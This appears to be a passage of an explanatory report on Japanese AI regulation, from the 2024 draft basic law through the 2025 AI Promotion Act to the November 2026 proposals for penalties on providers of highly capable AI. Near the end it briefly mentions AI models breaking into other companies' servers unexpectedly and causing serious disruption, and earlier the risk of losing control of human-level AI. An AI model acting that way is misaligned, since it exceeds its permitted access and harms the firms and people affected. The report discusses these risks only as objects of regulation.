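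The team had also heard from others while preparing the white paper. Kojin Oshiba, Hiroki Habuka and Masashi Namatame of the AI Governance Association, an industry group, spoke about AI governance on 21 February, five days after the volunteers presented the draft. Two banking groups and two insurers spoke about the use of AI in finance on 5 March. Two days later the team discussed government policy on advanced AI with Matsuo and Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. The party's list of meetings records the topics and speakers but none of the arguments, so it does not show whether the speakers supported a binding law.

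## What the government adopted, May 2024 to December 2026

Six weeks after the project team published its white paper, the government itself took up the question of a binding law. On 22 May 2024, the AI Strategy Team, a group of officials from several ministries, presented a paper on AI regulation to the AI Strategy Council, according to the council's minutes (AI Strategy Council, 2024). The officials had begun their research in November 2023, while METI and MIC were still drafting the guidelines. Critics had told them that voluntary rules might not reduce the risks enough and that healthy competition might need some regulation.

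The AI Strategy Team divided AI businesses by role and by risk. It thought the guidelines were enough for low-risk developers, many of them start-ups and researchers, and for low-risk providers and users. Industry laws would deal with high-risk uses such as medical devices. For developers of high-risk AI, such as large foundation models, the team suggested considering whether Japan needed a law to supplement the guidelines, because companies further down the chain would find it hard to correct a dangerous model.

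The law the officials sketched for those developers resembled the draft basic law. It would require suitable internal systems and disclosure, leave the details to a body such as AISI, and cover foreign companies. The officials also wanted to study measures against supplying or using AI in Japan if its developer ignored the rules, which could have helped with the foreign companies that the February draft could hardly reach.

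The team also warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. Officials who cannot see inside a model may depend on its developer to explain it, so the team wanted AISI to gather its own specialists. But the paper only asked whether a law was needed, and the government gave that question to a new panel.

### Why the 2025 report preferred voluntary action

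The panel, the AI Institutional Study Group, first met on 2 August 2024, in a joint meeting with the AI Strategy Council. Slides by Fumiko Kudo, a member from Osaka University, quote Prime Minister Kishida telling the members that Japan should build on the guidelines and take measures according to the size of the risk. The minutes, *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回） 合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), list Ikegai and Tonomura, who co-wrote the draft basic law, as members of the study group. Okada, who also co-wrote the draft, sat on the council.

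The study group held seven meetings and heard from 15 researchers, companies and others. Its report, *中間とりまとめ* (AI Strategy Council and AI Institutional Study Group, 2025), is dated 4 February 2025. The group recommended using existing laws first, respecting companies' own efforts, and imposing new legal restrictions only where voluntary action could not be expected to work.

The group accepted that penalties make rules easier to enforce, but objected mainly that they could discourage innovation. Japanese companies take compliance seriously, it wrote, and might hold back from research and new services more than a law required. Defining clearly what a law prohibited would also take time. The group added that a law could have some effect without penalties by stating what companies must do.

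The argument about Japanese caution is weaker against a law that covers only a few frontier developers. The group itself observed that foreign companies provided much of the generative AI used in Japan, so such a law would have applied mostly to them.

The report also contains evidence for more regulation. In an international survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation, and only 13% thought existing rules made it safe to use. The group's table of AI risks lists the existing laws that deal with each one. Most risks have several, such as defamation and fraud laws for deepfakes, but the table lists "none" for the risk that people lose control of an AI with human-level abilities. The group left such dangers for further study.

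Foreign examples gave more mixed support for binding rules than they had in May 2024. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and in September California passed laws on labelling AI-generated content and disclosing training data. But on 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which was the basis for the federal reporting duty that the volunteers and the AI Strategy Team had both cited.

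The study group had made its choice before the revocation, so the revocation cannot explain its preference. Jiji Press reported on 26 December 2024 that the council had settled the report, including the limit on new regulation. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba told officials that day to submit a bill to the Diet soon. Trump had won the election in November, so the members may have expected American policy to change, but the reasons they gave were mostly about Japan.

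### The AI Promotion Act

The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office. Much of the act organises the government's own work. It created an AI Strategy Headquarters, led by the prime minister and including every minister, and requires a basic plan for AI. It also commits the state to supporting research, training people and preparing guidelines in line with international norms.

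Its provisions on companies are short. A summary of the articles appears in Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026), a news report on the later review of the act:

- Article 7 requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with the measures of national and local government.
- Article 16 has the state gather information on AI and analyse cases in which improper development or use has violated people's rights. The state can then give companies guidance, advice and information.
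- A review clause requires the government to examine how the act is working, in light of developments at home and abroad, and to take any measures needed.

Neither article carries a penalty. Suppose officials learn that a chatbot has helped a criminal defraud hundreds of people, and ask its developer how the safeguards failed. The developer should cooperate under Article 7. If it refuses, officials can ask again or advise it to cooperate, but the act does not let them force it to answer. They would have to rely on another law, such as the criminal code.

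The act adopted the parts of the 2024 plan that were easiest to agree on. It supports AI development, as the first part of the draft basic law would have done, and leaves the management of risk largely to voluntary action. It also gives the government a legal basis for asking companies questions, but it contains no special category for frontier developers and none of the draft's seven duties, regular reports or inspections. The project team had asked for a minimum of binding duties for the riskiest models, and in that sense the government had not yet carried out the team's plan.

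### The guidelines after version 1.0

METI and MIC meanwhile kept revising the guidelines. Version 1.01, released on 22 November 2024, mainly updated the text. Version 1.1 followed in 2025 and version 1.2 in March 2026. The ministries had promised a "living document" that they would update as needed.

The next revision, due in March 2027, may change more. A group of experts has been reviewing the part of the guidelines on AI risks since August 2026, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ* (2026). By its third meeting, on 26 October, the group had moved from a draft list of risks to a way of classifying them, along with some basic principles. The Information-technology Promotion Agency, the public body that hosts AISI, published a summary of that meeting in November. The organisers have not released their own papers from any of the three meetings, so companies cannot yet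 see what they might be asked to do.

### The party's later papers

In the LDP, a successor body, the AI and web3 Subcommittee, took over the subject. In December 2025 it published an urgent recommendation on AISI, *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025). The subcommittee wanted developers around the world to commission AISI to evaluate their frontier models before release, and wanted AISI to become better at assessing cyber risks. It used Britain's institute as its benchmark. Developers would commission these evaluations voluntarily, so the recommendation would strengthen the state's expertise more than its legal powers.

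In May 2026, the subcommittee published its main paper, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026). It listed the guidelines among the achievements of three years of Japanese AI policy and wrote that the "comprehensive legal framework" the party had proposed had taken shape as the AI Promotion Act. This account is generous, because the act lacks the binding duties that the party had requested in 2024.

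The subcommittee called the act "a starting point, not a destination", and argued that Japan should stop debating AI policy only as a choice between more and less regulation. It proposed to "design trust" through rules, technical controls such as audits and model evaluation, and better understanding among the people who use AI. The 2026 strategy treats hard law as one part of a wider system, giving it a less distinct place than the 2024 white paper did.

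### The proposals of November 2026

The government returned to hard law on 28 October 2026, when a Cabinet Office working group began to review the AI Promotion Act under the act's review clause. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told an international conference on 9 November that the review was under way. George Shishido of the University of Tokyo chairs the seven-member working group, which includes Ikegai, Okada and Tonomura. All three had served on the panels that preceded the 2025 act.

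At the first meeting, members discussed the weaknesses of Article 16. One thought that voluntary information-gathering worked only in some cases, and that it might be time to require some disclosure by law. Another pointed out that the article is written for cases where rights have already been violated, and asked whether officials should also be able to demand a report when there was only a risk of a violation. Members also noted that industry laws apply close to the point of use and do not cover the development and testing of models.

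On 11 November the Cabinet Office officials supporting the group proposed a narrow law. They divided AI by capability and risks by type, and the law would cover only one of the four combinations, highly capable AI and certain specified risks. Existing laws and guidelines would deal with the rest. This is close to the project team's idea of voluntary rules for nearly everyone and binding duties for a few. The new law would require safety measures and reports, and let the state make recommendations and issue orders, with penalties for disobeying an order.

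The group's outline of 18 November added some details, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026). The specified risks are misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with weapons such as biological or nuclear ones, and unexpected AI behavior that causes serious disruption. The law would cover providers whose AI could play a central part in such harm. A company that only built another firm's AI into its own product would probably not have the same duties, because the group thought the original provider was better placed to make the AI safe.

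The group also argued for a law on the new ground that some companies had not cooperated with surveys the government carried out under Article 16. The outline does not identify the companies or surveys, or give the number of refusals, so it is impossible to judge how serious the problem was. Even so, this reason matters more than the predictions in the 2024 draft, because it concerns how companies responded when the state asked them for information. It also at least partly meets the study group's 2025 test. If some companies will not answer voluntarily, a duty to answer is the kind of regulation the study group was willing to accept.

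The penalties would be "indirect", in that the state could punish a company for defying its demands but not simply for having weak safeguards. The outline is not quite consistent about which demands count. In one passage, the group refers to companies that ignore a recommendation or a request for a report. In its list of provisions, it refers to breaches of reporting duties and orders, much like the narrower of the two versions in the 2024 slides. Under the second wording, the state might also be able to penalise a company for failing to report a serious incident before being asked.

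### What the companies wanted

The working group heard from NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions (a Japanese developer in the SoftBank group), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 11 November. Sakana AI and OpenAI kept their submissions private. The submissions from Anthropic, Google and SB Intuitions show that the industry was divided on how much the law should require.

Anthropic said voluntary efforts by developers were insufficient and supported clear rules and government oversight for frontier developers. It proposed legal duties to report serious incidents and to publish or submit a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to accept the same evaluation and report, and Japan to count reports made under the Hiroshima AI Process towards the legal duty. This would save international companies much work, but Japanese officials would have less say over what the reports contained.

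Google advised against a rigid approach and opposed any duties that companies would have to meet before offering an AI service. If Japan required incident reports, Google wanted them to fit the existing system for reporting cyber incidents and to cover only cases such as those that had caused serious harm in Japan. That limit would reduce paperwork but exclude some of the most useful warnings, such as a developer's report of a dangerous flaw that nobody had yet exploited. The working group went further than Google wanted, writing in its outline that the government must be able to collect information quickly when serious harm is likely as well as when it has happened.

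SB Intuitions was most concerned about equal treatment. It argued that a law that didn't reach foreign companies and servers would burden the domestic companies that obeyed it. Google similarly wanted safety standards to apply to companies regardless of their size, their home country or whether they released their models' weights. Both companies wanted limits on reporting, and the group's outline includes promises to protect trade secrets and avoid duplicate procedures. BSA had asked for much the same in 2024.

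### The 2024 and 2026 designs compared

The table compares the outline of 18 November with the draft that Tonomura and colleagues presented in February 2024.

| | Draft basic law, 2024 | Working group's outline, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers designated by the state for their models' scale and purpose | Providers of highly capable AI services used in Japan; threshold undecided |
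| Duties | Seven, including outside safety tests, cybersecurity and publishing a model's limits | Measures to protect against the specified risks |
| Reports | Regular reports on the seven duties, and more on demand after a breach or incident | Reports of serious harm, and reports on demand |
| Penalties | For breaches of reporting duties and orders or, in a second version, of the duties themselves | For breaches of reporting duties and orders; type and size undecided |
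| Foreign firms | Covered, with the exact reach left open | Covered if their AI has a certain level of use in Japan |
| AISI | A possible recipient of the regular reports | A larger role, with details undecided |

Both designs single out a small number of companies, require them to manage risks and report to the state, and use orders as a main means of enforcement. The 2026 outline covers a narrower range of risks than the draft. For example, a flaw that made a model reveal a bank's customer records could have triggered the draft's duties on vulnerabilities and information-sharing, but it would probably remain a matter for data protection law under the 2026 outline unless it caused much wider disruption.

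With the change from developers to providers, the new law would not seem to cover a company that trains a very capable model but keeps it for its own use, since that company provides no service in Japan. It is also unclear what the state could do about a model that anyone can download and whose developer is unknown. A member raised this problem at the first meeting, and the volunteers' draft had no good answer to it either.

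Supervision may be weaker too. The five items the group wanted in the law leave out regular reports and privately written standards, both central to the 2024 draft. Without regular reports, officials might not discover weak safeguards until something went wrong. AISI could find some of them by testing models itself, if its larger role includes the necessary access and staff.

On 27 November the government outlined a bill to amend the act, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). According to a Kyodo News report carried by the Chinese portal Sina, companies would have to make their AI refuse questions about cyberattack methods or making biological weapons, and prevent it from breaking into other companies' servers unexpectedly. If a company's measures were inadequate, the state would recommend improvements, then issue an order, and impose a penalty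 only if the company still refused. People and businesses that use the AI would face no penalties.

The size of the penalties is less certain. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a Pakistani technology site, reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), prison terms of up to a year and on-site inspections. Neither the outline of 18 November nor the Jiji report contains these figures. If they are right, the maximum fine would be a hundred times that of the platform law, but still below the $1 million maximum under California's law. For general-purpose models, the EU can fine a company 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover. A large developer could easily afford the Japanese fine, though the risk of prison for an individual might be a stronger deterrent.

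In early December 2026 the AI Promotion Act still carried no penalties. The government planned to finish the bill soon and submit it to the Diet, but it had not decided how capable an AI must be, or how many Japanese users it must have, for the new duties to apply.
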